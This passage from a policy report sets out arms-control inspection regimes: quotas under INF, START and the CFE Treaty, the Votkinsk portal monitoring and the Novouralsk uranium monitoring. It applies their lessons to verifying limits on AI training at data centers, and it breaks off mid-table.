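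The random selection makes this strong evidence that inspections themselves caused the improvement. But the study compared inspection with no inspection, so it doesn't show that random inspections work better than scheduled ones. Employers also have their own reasons to prevent injuries, and an inspector who points out a missing guard on a machine is partly giving free advice. The closest equivalent at a data center would be carelessness, such as incomplete logs or a fine-tuning job put in the wrong category. The study is much weaker evidence of how inspections would affect a government that has decided to break an agreement.

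Extra visits did far less in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the state's pollution regulator, covering 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants and had to assign the extra visits at random. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but compliance improved only slightly and average emissions did not fall significantly.

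The researchers' explanation is that the regulator already knew which plants to inspect. When it chose for itself, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be the dirtiest as many as ten times. It also reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, and the random visits found few of them. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

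This result is a reason not to spend a whole inspection budget on random visits. It also fits the deterrence calculation, in which more detection achieves little if no penalty follows. But the regulator in Gujarat had useful information about which plants were dirty, such as readings from earlier visits. A new AI inspectorate would start with no record of past violations, and a state that hid its work well might look like the most compliant one. Governments would also be more likely than factory owners to call targeted visits political. A reasonable compromise is to guarantee every large site a minimum rate of random visits and send the remaining inspectors to sites where there is evidence of a possible violation. Any yearly limit on inspections in the treaty would force a trade-off between random and targeted visits.

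## Setting a yearly limit on inspections

A state that agrees to inspections usually wants a limit on how many it has to accept. Staff have to escort the inspectors and find records for them, and each visit may interrupt work at the site. Inspectors may also learn secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. During the American debate over the Chemical Weapons Convention, some people worried that visits to chemical plants would make industrial espionage easier. Between rivals, the limit normally applies to both sides, so a government that wants more visits abroad has to accept more at home.

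A cap limits λ, the average number of visits a year in the earlier formulas, and inspectors must divide the allowed visits among all declared sites. As in Dresher's game, an operator who counts the visits knows when none are left.

### Fixed quotas for missile bases

The simplest design is a fixed number of visits a year for each side. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That allowed each side a maximum of 185 visits over thirteen years, not counting the permanent monitoring of one missile plant in each country. The inspections ended on May 31, 2001, according to International Information Programs, a US government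 information service.

The quota shrank because inspectors had less to do over time. Under the treaty (Reagan Library, 1987), both sides had three years to get rid of the missiles. After that, inspectors only had to confirm that none had come back. Declared data centers would keep running and would probably get faster, so a declining quota would suit them badly.

START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, divided its yearly inspection quota by purpose. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* counts four types of short-notice visit, totaling 28 a year. One type let inspectors check that a missile carried no more warheads than its owner had declared. Each side could make ten of these visits a year, with no more than two at any one base.

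New START, which replaced it in 2011, allowed 18 inspections a year. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) describes ten Type One inspections, at sites with deployed weapons, and eight Type Two inspections, at sites with only non-deployed weapons. A Type One inspection combined two types from the earlier treaty, checking both the declared data and the warheads on a missile.

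New START cut the yearly quota of inspections from 28 to 18, but the number allowed per site rose about 29%, from 0.40 to 0.51 a year, because inspectors had to cover only 35 sites in Russia instead of 70 in four former Soviet republics. Supporters of the treaty argued that the smaller quota lost nothing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts the 18 visits as equivalent to 28 of the old ones, and quotes Admiral Mullen, then the top American military officer, as finding "almost twice as many inspections per facility" as before. That figure is correct only if each Type One visit counts as two. Combining inspections could also reduce the number of visits needed at data centers, since a single visit could cover both a count of the chips and a check of the records.

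### Limits that grow with the number of sites

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Its *Protocol on Inspection* sets each state's inspection quota as a percentage of its "objects of verification", such as brigades, air regiments and storage depots. One site may contain several objects.

| Period | Visits as a share of objects | Visits to a state with 400 objects |
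|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 80 |
| Each of the next three years | 10% | 40 |
| The following 120 days | 20% | 80 |
| Each later year | 15% | 60 |

Inspections are most frequent when there is a new declaration to check, first of the original forces and then of what remains after the cuts. In those two periods, inspectors visit about four times as often as they do later. A data center agreement could also schedule more frequent inspections at the start, when inspectors have to confirm the declared number of chips at every site.

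The protocol also bars any state from using more than half of another's quota in a year, or from inspecting a member of its own alliance more than five times a year. Visits by allies count against the inspected state's quota, so without the second rule allies could use up one another's quotas and keep their rivals out. An AI agreement would need the same protection if states inspected each other, but not if an international inspectorate made all the visits.

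Challenge inspections count toward the same quota. In the long final phase, a state with a quota of 60 visits a year has to accept up to 13 challenge inspections, and each one leaves one fewer visit for declared sites. To save on travel, a team can inspect several sites on one trip. It has 48 hours for the first site and 36 for each one after that, up to a total of ten days, which is enough for six inspections.

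The Chemical Weapons Convention sets different inspection rules for different classes of plant. For sites that make the more dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals, the convention's model for *Facility Agreements* bases the frequency of visits on a risk assessment. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in large quantities, the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* limits each site to two inspections a year. It also limits the combined number of inspections a state can receive each year at Schedule 3 sites and a class of other chemical plants. That limit is three plus 5% of the state's declared sites in those two classes, or 20 if that is lower.

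A state with 100 such sites therefore has to accept at most eight visits a year. The limit reaches its maximum of 20 visits at 340 sites, and beyond that, adding sites lowers the share that can be visited each year. US regulations from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) apply this maximum of 20 to the United States. Unlike the CFE Treaty, the convention does not count challenge inspections toward these caps.

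Its other useful feature is how it picks sites. The inspectorate draws them at random, usually by computer, with odds that depend on geography and on what it knows about each plant and its chemicals. Neither the host nor a rival government chooses the target. The same method could make large data centers more likely to be drawn.

### The IAEA's limit on inspection days

The IAEA's standard agreement limits inspectors' time at each plant, measured in person-days. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to the plant for up to eight hours. For most plants, the yearly maximum depends on E, the plant's inventory or annual throughput of nuclear material, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For enriched uranium, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so a tonne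 enriched to 5% counts as 2.5.

| Plant | Maximum routine inspection in a year |
|---|---|
| Any plant with up to 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Larger reactors and sealed stores | 50 person-days |
| Other plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is higher |
| All other plants | 100 + 0.4 × E person-days |

For a plant with 900 kg of plutonium, the limit is 30 × √900, or 900 person-days. That is enough for two inspectors every day of the year and a third on about half the days. For the fuel plant in the earlier example, with 40 kg of plutonium, the formula gives only 190, so the minimum of 450 applies, which is still more than one inspector every day. The limit is therefore high enough to allow continuous inspection at the plants that matter most, while a reactor gets less than one person-day a week.

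A limit on time lets inspectors decide how to divide their effort. With 450 person-days, they could make a dozen long visits or send a pair of inspectors for a day on 225 occasions. At a data center without trustworthy records, the short visits would be much better at catching a run in progress. Very brief checks are at a disadvantage, though, because an inspector who stays for an hour still uses a whole person-day.

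### New START's record

Both sides used New START's quota heavily while inspections lasted. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* shows that by October 2012, with at least three months of the treaty year left, the United States had made 14 of its 18 visits and Russia 12. The Americans had one Type One and three Type Two inspections left. Only Type One inspections were allowed at bases with deployed weapons, so Russia knew that those bases would get at most one more visit before February.

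With 18 visits a year among 35 sites, inspectors would visit an average Russian site about once every two years. Even so, Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the negotiations, told senators that each side would know the other had "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reports. Warner was arguing for ratification, but his argument is reasonable for missiles because they last far longer than a training run.

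The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits on weapons but stopped following its verification rules. The United States called the suspension unlawful and took countermeasures.

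New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that President Trump did not accept the offer. Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, but the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) says China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. The three presidents agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 to begin a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps toward limiting arsenals.

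Between the halt and the expiry, each side missed about a hundred visits that the quota would have allowed. A quota only sets a maximum, and a host can reduce the actual number of visits to zero by refusing entry. Negotiators of an AI agreement would be wise to settle in advance what happens when inspectors lose access, for example by requiring a site to shut down its chips if they can't get in for more than a few days.

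### Unused visits and repeat visits

The CFE Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention set their limits for each year separately, so a visit not made by the end of the year is lost. This prevents inspectors from saving up visits and making them all at once, but it also pushes them to use up what is left in the final weeks, when operators can expect them. Letting inspectors carry over a few unused visits would reduce this problem. If inspectors with 18 visits a year could carry over up to six, a host would never face more than 24 in a year, and an operator who had counted 18 could not be sure that no more were coming.

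Limits on repeat visits protect a single company or base from harassment, but they also let an operator know when its routine inspections are over for the year. If a chemical plant receives its two routine inspections by the end of March, only a challenge inspection could bring inspectors back before January. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in those nine months. The IAEA's standard agreement instead lets a state ask for consultations if it thinks the agency is concentrating too heavily on particular plants. This seems a better model for data centers, because the most important sites need the most visits.

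### Eighteen visits spread over many data centers

Suppose a state accepts New START's limit of 18 visits a year, and inspectors pick the dates and sites at random, with every site equally likely. The table shows how the results change as the number of declared data centers grows. The last two columns cover a 12-day run at one site and assume that inspectors who visit during the run always recognize it.

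| Declared data centers | Average gap between visits to a site | Chance of catching the run in progress | Chance of finding it if records last 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 months | 3% | 38% |
| 100 | 5.6 years | 0.6% | 9% |
| 500 | 28 years | 0.1% | 2% |

With 20 sites and good records, this quota might be enough to deter cheating. Most detections would come after the run had ended, so the penalty would need to be about 2.7 times the gain. With 100 sites, it would need to be 11 times. Without records, 18 visits are far too few in all three cases.

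Borrowing a scaled quota from another treaty wouldn't solve this. The CFE Treaty's long-term quota of 15% of sites a year would leave an average of 6.7 years between inspections of each data center, however many the state had. That gap is shorter than under a fixed quota of 18 inspections a year for a state with 500 sites, but much longer for a state with 20. The Chemical Weapons Convention's formula would give average gaps of 5, 12.5 and 25 years for states with 20, 100 and 500 sites. Visiting each site once a month on average would take 240 inspections a year for 20 sites and 6,000 for 500.

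### A quota for sites of very unequal size

Counting sites also treats small and giant data centers alike. Consider a state with one site of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, nine of 100,000 and ninety of 5,000. If every site has the same chance of a visit, inspectors making 18 visits a year would reach the largest about once every five and a half years, although it has 43% of the state's computing capacity. If the quota depended on the number of sites, the state could also reduce it by merging several data centers into one.

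Computing capacity is a better basis for dividing visits, because a site with ten times the capacity needs ten times as many visits for the same chance of catching a given run. But if the 18 visits were divided strictly by capacity, each small site would wait an average of 26 years for a visit, even though a site with 5,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 56 hours. Small sites therefore need a guaranteed minimum number of visits.

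One possible rule is one visit a year for every site, plus one for each full 10,000 H100-equivalents. For this state, that comes to 290 visits a year.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Visits a year to each site | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of catching that run in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 101 | 28 hours | 28% |
| 100,000 | 11 | 12 days | 30% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 231 days | 47% |

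In this illustrative example, a quota based on capacity gives similar protection at the two larger sizes. It would also rise automatically when an operator installed more chips. Inspectors should be free to return to a site at any time, and challenge inspections should not count toward the quota, so that inspectors don't have to save routine visits in case a suspicion comes up later.

The size of each inspection team can grow much more slowly than the number of visits. The sample of 23 servers calculated earlier for a site with 10,000 H100s would only need to grow to 24 for a site with a million. The IAEA's square-root rule, under which four times as much plutonium doubles the permitted effort, would therefore allow enough work on each visit. But it would allow too few visits, because a million-chip site would get only ten times as many as a 10,000-chip site, although its runs finish a hundred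 times faster.

A yearly quota of visits stops making sense for the largest sites. Inspectors would visit the largest one every three or four days on average, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP there would take only 17 minutes. Above some size, the agreement should replace the quota with a right to keep inspectors or instruments at the site permanently.

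## Inspectors at the factory gate: Votkinsk and Magna

American inspectors lived outside a missile plant at Votkinsk, Russia, from July 1988 until December 2009. For the first 13 of those years, Soviet and later Russian inspectors had a matching post at a plant in Magna, Utah. Both teams checked what came out through the gates but could not enter the plants. They were there to confirm that no banned missile ever left, which occasional visits could not have done.

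### A permitted missile that resembled a banned one

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, a mobile missile with two stages (rocket sections that burn one after the other), but not the SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile with three. The Soviet Union had assembled SS-20s at Votkinsk and was still assembling SS-25s there. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history, the two missiles had physically similar first stages and canisters close in size and weight, and they left the plant in similar railcars. The SS-25's second stage was only 20 cm longer than the SS-20's.

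American officials worried that the Soviets might hide SS-20s in SS-25 canisters at the plant. Every missile assembled at Votkinsk had to leave through the gate, but inspectors who came once a month would have seen only the missiles on site that day. Any that had left between visits would have been on mobile launchers, and such missiles are very hard to find by design (Lewis, 2009, *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility*). Short-notice visits elsewhere couldn't have solved this problem, because inspectors could go only to the 133 Soviet facilities that the treaty listed.

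The United States had no comparable plant, so to keep the arrangement reciprocal, the treaty let the Soviet Union monitor a former production site, Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until 1987. Both sides would lose their monitoring rights if, after the second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling a missile that resembled a banned one.

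### What the inspectors could check

Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at its post, day and night, for up to 13 years. The first teams, 24 Americans and 22 Soviets, arrived on July 2, 1988.

The treaty's inspection protocol made large cargo easy to watch by requiring it to leave through one main gate. The site could have at most two other exits, both with sensors. Aircraft could not land inside the fence except in an emergency. Inspectors also patrolled the perimeter, which was 4.7 km long at Votkinsk and about 3 km at Magna. Before a shipment reached the gate, the host had to declare it if it was large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile or the missile's longest stage.

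| What came out | What the inspectors could do |
|---|---|
| A vehicle too small or too light to hold a banned missile or its longest stage | Weigh and measure it, then let it go |
| A large vehicle that the host said held no missile | Look inside, and have the host show that any large container held nothing banned |
| A vehicle that the host said held a permitted missile | Weigh and measure the canister, make an image of its contents, and open a canister eight times a year |

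Opening eight canisters a year would probably miss a single hidden SS-20, but would probably find at least one if there were many. Suppose the plant shipped 40 missiles a year and one of them was an SS-20. Inspectors opening eight canisters at random would have a 20% chance of finding it. If ten were SS-20s, their chance of finding at least one would be 92%. To check every missile, the Americans wanted an X-ray machine at the gate.

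### Shifts, staff and equipment

The On-Site Inspection Agency, which the US Defense Department set up in early 1988, ran the American post. At first, a duty officer and three inspectors watched the gate on each shift. American inspectors always worked in pairs and took measurements only with Soviet escorts present. One member of the team later described 12-hour shifts in a small metal building full of monitoring equipment. At Magna, Soviet inspectors worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals.

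Most of the Americans at Votkinsk were contractors. By the fall of 1988, the Hughes Technical Services Company had 23 people there, including engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, physician assistants and cooks. Military officers led the team and dealt with Soviet officials. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) says that staff rotated every three weeks at Votkinsk and every month at Magna.

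Each week, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the plant at Magna. The Soviet inspectors observed or inspected every vehicle that left, but most needed little attention. They were looking for anything at least as large as the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters across. They began with a tape measure and a fixed measuring rod, because their full set of equipment would not be ready for more than a year.

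The Americans also started without most of their equipment. In January 1989, the US Air Force flew ten planeloads of furnishings and equipment to the nearest large city. Soviet engineers prepared the ground and built the housing, while the inspectors installed traffic gates, cameras and infrared devices that measured the outline of passing vehicles. These were working by June 1989, a year after the treaty took effect, but the X-ray machine took until March 1990.

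The delay mattered less because inspectors could measure a missile canister by hand. Data center inspectors might not have such a simple substitute. If they needed special instruments to recognize a prohibited run, an operator could complete many runs in the year it took to install them. The instruments would have to be ready before the limits took effect, or the chips would have to stay off until they were ready.

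### The CargoScan dispute

The X-ray machine, called CargoScan, was big enough to scan a railcar. A cable pulled the car through while the machine measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. Its designers meant it to distinguish an SS-25 from an SS-20 without revealing sensitive details of the permitted missile. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) puts the machine's cost at about $40 million, including research and development.

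In December 1989, the two governments signed a memorandum on the machine's requirements and installation. American technicians installed the X-ray source in January and declared the system ready, but Soviet officials disagreed. In late February they raised concerns about X-ray safety, the storage of the magnetic tapes and the joint operating procedures. The American commander replied that the treaty and the memorandum already authorized the scans. Justin Lifflander, a former inspector, wrote in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Soviets also worried about what the X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel and what they might reveal about its design.

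On March 1, 1990, a railcar carrying a missile left the Votkinsk plant. The inspectors measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to move the car into a building in the American compound, where they watched it together for eight days while their governments talked. The wait was expensive for the plant because the Soviet Defense Ministry fined it for late deliveries. Soviet officials put the amount at $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay.

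On the evening of March 9, the Soviets announced that the car was leaving. The American commander said that the United States had been denied its treaty rights, and asked for photographs and for the canister to be opened. Inspectors shone flashlights inside and saw three stages, which suggested an SS-25. Two more missile cars left the same day after inspection by hand, despite American objections.

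Three missiles had therefore left without a scan, and the official history mentions an open canister for only one of them. A look into an open canister was weaker evidence than an X-ray. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk from the first year of inspections, Lajoie, then director of the On-Site Inspection Agency, had explained that it was hard to see past the third stage through the open end, while the second stage concerned the Americans most.

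Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Both governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days on the technical issues. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the machine do what the memorandum required. By the end of March, the inspectors were scanning missiles. According to The Moscow Times, the United States classified the incident as an "ambiguity", not a violation.

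Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, conclude from three other disputes that politics often matters more than technology in settling compliance disputes. Experts can find a technical solution if both governments want one. CargoScan fits this pattern, since both sides wanted the treaty to work. The two governments failed to settle a later dispute over a Russian cruise missile that the United States said violated the same treaty. The United States first made that accusation more than a decade after INF inspections had ended, when relations were getting worse.

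The inspectors at Votkinsk could measure, photograph and protest, but they couldn't stop a railcar from leaving. That was tolerable because a few hidden SS-20s would not have changed the military balance. Podvig and Woolf describe the usual aim of American and Soviet verification as finding militarily significant violations early enough to respond. At a data center, a single run might be the whole violation, so inspectors who could only protest would be much less useful.

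The parked railcar is a better model. If an operator objected that a new instrument might expose customers' data or model weights, the agreement could require the affected chips to stay idle until experts settled the matter. Because idle chips are expensive, the operator would have a reason to settle quickly. But inspectors could abuse the rule by inventing objections, so it would need a time limit and a way to appeal.

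### What the posts cost

The Congressional Budget Office estimated what the inspections cost the United States, in millions of 1990 dollars.

| Activity | Setting up | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| Running the American post at Votkinsk | 45–50 | 10–20 |
| Hosting the Soviet post at Magna | 105–110 | 20–30 |
| Short-notice visits to Soviet bases | – | 1–2 |

These figures are rough. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a review by auditors for the US Congress, found the treaty's costs hard to identify because agencies left out many salaries and did not always record treaty costs separately.

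Hosting inspectors cost more than sending them, mainly because of the need for secrecy. The United States reportedly spent about $100 million to secure communications around Magna so that inspectors living nearby could not pick up information unrelated to the treaty. Magna also needed more American staff than Votkinsk, with 50 to 60 per rotation compared with 30. A country that hosted a rival's inspectors beside a leading AI company's data center would probably want similar communications security.

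The table also allows a comparison between a permanent post and repeated visits. If $1–2 million paid for the full quota of 20 short-notice visits in a year, each visit cost $50,000–100,000, and running the post at Votkinsk cost as much as about 200 visits. A post would therefore be a very expensive replacement for monthly inspections. It looks much cheaper when runs are short, because by the earlier calculations a 90% chance of catching a 28-hour run requires 720 random visits a year, which would cost $36–72 million at this price. Unlike a visiting team, however, the team at Votkinsk did not get inside the building.

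### From finding banned missiles to counting permitted ones

Willford (1997), in *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*, reports that portal monitoring continued without interruption as the Soviet Union, one of the two parties to the INF Treaty, broke up. INF monitoring ended at both plants on May 31, 2001, along with the treaty's other inspections.

The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START I, which had given them a second set of monitoring rights there. They had begun using these rights in January 1995, when they also began monitoring at a post in Pavlograd, Ukraine, that closed after five months. START limited the number of long-range missiles, so the inspectors now also had to keep track of permitted missiles. According to DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the Pentagon agency then running the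 post, inspectors measured and looked into each canister and recorded a unique identifier on every SS-25 and SS-27. START did not allow X-ray images.

Russia had a matching right to monitor a missile plant at Promontory, Utah. It lost that right in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped producing the missile assembled there. From June 2001, American inspectors still lived at a Russian plant, but no Russian inspectors lived at an American one. Both treaties tied monitoring rights to what a plant produced, so a change in production on one side could make the arrangement one-sided. An AI agreement could have the same problem if one country had most of the large data centers.

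START expired on December 5, 2009, and the inspectors left. The Washington Times (2009) reported that week that American politicians disagreed about who was responsible. Congressional officials said the Obama administration claimed to be "stuck" with a deal made under President Bush. Paula DeSutter, who had handled verification for Bush, replied that the deal had only been a proposal. It had left out Votkinsk because the Bush administration no longer wanted to limit missiles and so didn't need to count each one. DeSutter thought Obama, who did want to limit missiles, should have kept the post.

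A Republican Senate aide warned that Russia could now deploy "hundreds of missiles", while Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that how much was lost depended on what replaced the post. Regular inspections, data exchanges and intelligence could also help count Russia's missiles. New START later relied on these methods and had no permanent post at the factory gate.

### What a gate check could do at a data center

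A training run can start and finish without anything passing through the gate. Inspectors who live at the gate are always present, but their chance of recognizing a run (p in the formula for random visits) is close to zero.

Measuring the site's electricity use or waste heat from outside wouldn't solve this, because it can't reliably distinguish permitted jobs from prohibited ones. Scher and colleagues use a separate term, "chip-use verification", for methods that give insight into what particular chips are running. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise distinguish gathering chips into monitored facilities, which they treat as preparation, from checking what the chips do, which they treat as the way to catch prohibited work in progress.

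Gate checks could still show whether chips were moving in or out. Scher and Thiergart propose joint monitoring of a data center's fence and gates to prevent chip theft, and think it would be feasible in less than two years. They write that existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. Baker also suggests inspecting items that leave the site or particular rooms, to help find chips that an operator had hidden at a declared data center.

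*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats on-site inspection as an established but invasive way to see which chips are at a location. Gate checks would keep that inventory accurate between visits and detect new equipment. When Colossus 2 quadrupled its capacity in eight months, inspectors at the gate could have counted the racks as they arrived and shortened the time between inspections before the operator switched the new racks on.

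But chips are much harder to spot than missiles. At Magna, the inspectors could ignore anything smaller than a large rocket stage. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any group of connected chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which would fit in a van. Two servers alone pose little threat, since they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. But an operator who removed two servers every week would have 832 chips elsewhere after a year, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks. As with the gradual diversion of plutonium, inspectors would have to add up many small losses. They would need to check vans and service vehicles as well as trucks, and occasionally recount the chips inside the data center.

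The network connection is a second gate, and it matters more for the finished model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that joint monitoring of network traffic could reduce the risk of someone moving model weights improperly, but don't work out how. One option is to limit the speed of outgoing data. At 100 megabits per second, the 671-gigabyte model described earlier would take about 15 hours to leave, compared with minutes over a fast connection. That speed might be enough for a site that sends customers only text, but not for one that sends video.

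A chip factory resembles Votkinsk more closely than a data center does, because the factory's product is a physical object that has to leave before anyone can use it at scale. Inspectors at the gate could record each chip's serial number, as the Americans recorded missile identifiers, and other inspectors could later look for the same number at a declared data center. This would help them notice chips that had gone to a hidden site.

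Such a system would cover only the factories that inspectors knew about. Lajoie admitted that the one Soviet site where 30 Americans lived was probably not where the Soviet Union was most likely to cheat. He considered satellites and other intelligence more important than inspectors for verifying the treaty as a whole.

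## Permanent offices inside nuclear plants: Novouralsk, Portsmouth and Rokkasho

At a few nuclear plants, outside monitors have worked beside the process, unlike the inspectors at Votkinsk, who lived outside the fence and saw only what left the plant. American monitors opened an office at a uranium plant in Novouralsk, Russia, in 1996. The IAEA and Japan have equipped a plutonium plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, for continuous monitoring.

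### Warheads into reactor fuel

After the Soviet Union broke up, American officials feared that someone might steal the uranium from retired warheads or use it in new ones. In February 1993, the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of it over 20 years, for about $12 billion. The CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Fletcher Newton* (2026) gives the agreement's dates as 1993 to 2013.

Weapons-grade uranium contains more than 90% uranium-235, while power reactors use 3–5%. To make reactor fuel, Russian plants turned the weapons uranium into a gas and mixed it with "blendstock" containing at most 1.5% uranium-235. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), an audit of the monitoring, Russia had delivered 1,487 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium by the end of 1998, made from 51 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 2,040 warheads.

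The United States wanted to see the mixing because Russia could have enriched ordinary uranium to reactor grade, sold it, and kept the weapons material. Russia wanted to know that its uranium wasn't being enriched again for American weapons. Russia had monitoring rights at the Portsmouth enrichment plant in Ohio, which received the uranium, and at five factories that made it into fuel.

Russian officials made seven visits to American plants from 1996 through 1998. GAO does not describe a Russian office at Portsmouth like the American one at Novouralsk. Russia probably had less need for one, since Portsmouth's license barred the plant from making weapons-grade uranium and the United States no longer needed any for new weapons.

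### Daily access at one plant and six visits a year at three

| Russian plant | Work under the agreement | American access in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Novouralsk | Blending | Permanent office with daily access |
| Seversk | Cutting up weapon parts, converting the metal to gas, blending | Up to six visits a year, five days each |
| Zelenogorsk | Converting oxide to gas, blending | Same |
| Mayak, in Ozersk | Cutting up weapon parts, converting the metal to oxide | Same |

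At the last three plants, monitors had to announce each visit 30 working days (about six weeks) ahead. Six full visits a year covered 30 days, so monitors were absent 92% of the time, and the operator knew exactly when they would be absent.

The office at Novouralsk opened in August 1996, and periodic visits there stopped. Two to four monitors usually staffed it and rotated every two months. By March 1999, 55 people had served there. *HEU Transparency Program*, an Argonne National Laboratory summary of the office's work, describes the monitors' access as continuous, while GAO describes it as daily.

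The monitors put American seals on containers, watched the blending area and copied the plant's accounting records. They had no Russian certification to operate equipment, so Russian technicians ran the American portable detectors while the monitors watched.

The monitors could enter the plant every day, but they could ask for samples from the pipes at most four times a year, at random moments, and only until October 1998. Russian technicians took and analyzed 11 samples in all, for which the United States paid $124,391. The results showed that weapons-grade uranium was going into the mix, but each result covered only the moment when the sample was taken.

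### An instrument on the pipe

Two American laboratories, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, built equipment to fill the gaps between samples. It continuously measured the enrichment and flow of the gas at the point where the plant mixed it. Enrichment reveals the proportions of the mix. For example, to make 4% uranium from 90% uranium and 1.5% blendstock, weapons uranium has to make up

(4 − 1.5) ÷ (90 − 1.5) = 2.8%

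of the total, or about 1 kg for every 34 kg of blendstock. Flow shows how much uranium has gone through.

The specification allowed the flow measurement to be wrong by up to 20%. Novouralsk was due to blend 12 tonnes of weapons uranium in 1999, so a constant error of 20% would amount to 2.4 tonnes, or almost 100 warheads' worth. The instrument was therefore much better at confirming that blending was happening than at measuring how much uranium was blended.

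Russia had agreed to the equipment in October 1996 as part of a package of stronger measures, for which it received a $100 million advance on future deliveries. Installation at Novouralsk came two years late. Russian authorities first had to license and certify the equipment, and they worried about how the United States would use the data.

American staff finally installed and tested the monitoring equipment in early 1999. It measured enrichment accurately but needed adjustment to measure the amount of low-enriched uranium correctly. The two governments still disagreed about how the data would leave the plant and what to do if it contradicted the plant's own records. A Russian official described the installation as a pilot test, with no specific plans for the other two blending plants. American officials replied that Russia had already granted them the right to install the equipment at Zelenogorsk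 and any future blending plant.

### What the monitors could confirm

GAO concluded that the measures gave American officials confidence that Russia was diluting weapons-grade uranium. Officials would not be highly confident that all the uranium they bought came from this process until the continuous instruments were working at all three blending plants. Novouralsk was to handle only 40% of the uranium planned for 1999.

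The monitors could not follow the uranium through the whole process. They had no access to the sites where Russia dismantled warheads, and the new instruments could not show whether uranium had come from a weapon. At the plants that cut up the metal parts, they could see sealed containers before the cutting and metal chips afterwards. The shapes of the parts were secret, so American officials suggested covering the parts while monitors watched the cutting. Mayak was interested in a demonstration, but the Russian ministry had not approved it by 1999.

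About a third of the uranium delivered through 1998, including everything shipped in 1995, had left before monitoring began at the plants involved. The State and Energy Departments told the auditors that the gap was deliberate, because Russia needed the money and the United States wanted the material diluted and out of Russia quickly while negotiators worked out the details.

Records were useful too. In 1997, American monitors found that one delivered cylinder did not meet the agreement's requirements, and the United States refused to accept it under the deal. But until the auditors raised the matter, the Energy Department didn't routinely collect data from USEC, the American company that bought the uranium, on all the cylinders.

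### Why counting plutonium is not enough at Rokkasho

The Rokkasho plant is meant to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. It would handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, or 1,000 significant quantities, at its full capacity of 800 tonnes of fuel containing about 1% plutonium. Kuperman and colleagues quote Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project there, as saying that a 1% error comes to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. A 0.7% error would still leave 56 kg.

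As calculated earlier, inspectors can reliably detect only losses of at least 3.3 times the standard error. To reliably detect a loss of 8 kg, they would need a standard error of at most 2.4 kg. That is 0.03% of the plant's yearly plutonium, more than thirty times smaller than 1%.

The table shows the effect of taking accounts more often, assuming a steady flow all year and a standard error of 1%.

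| Time between accounts | Plutonium processed | Standard error | Smallest loss inspectors can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
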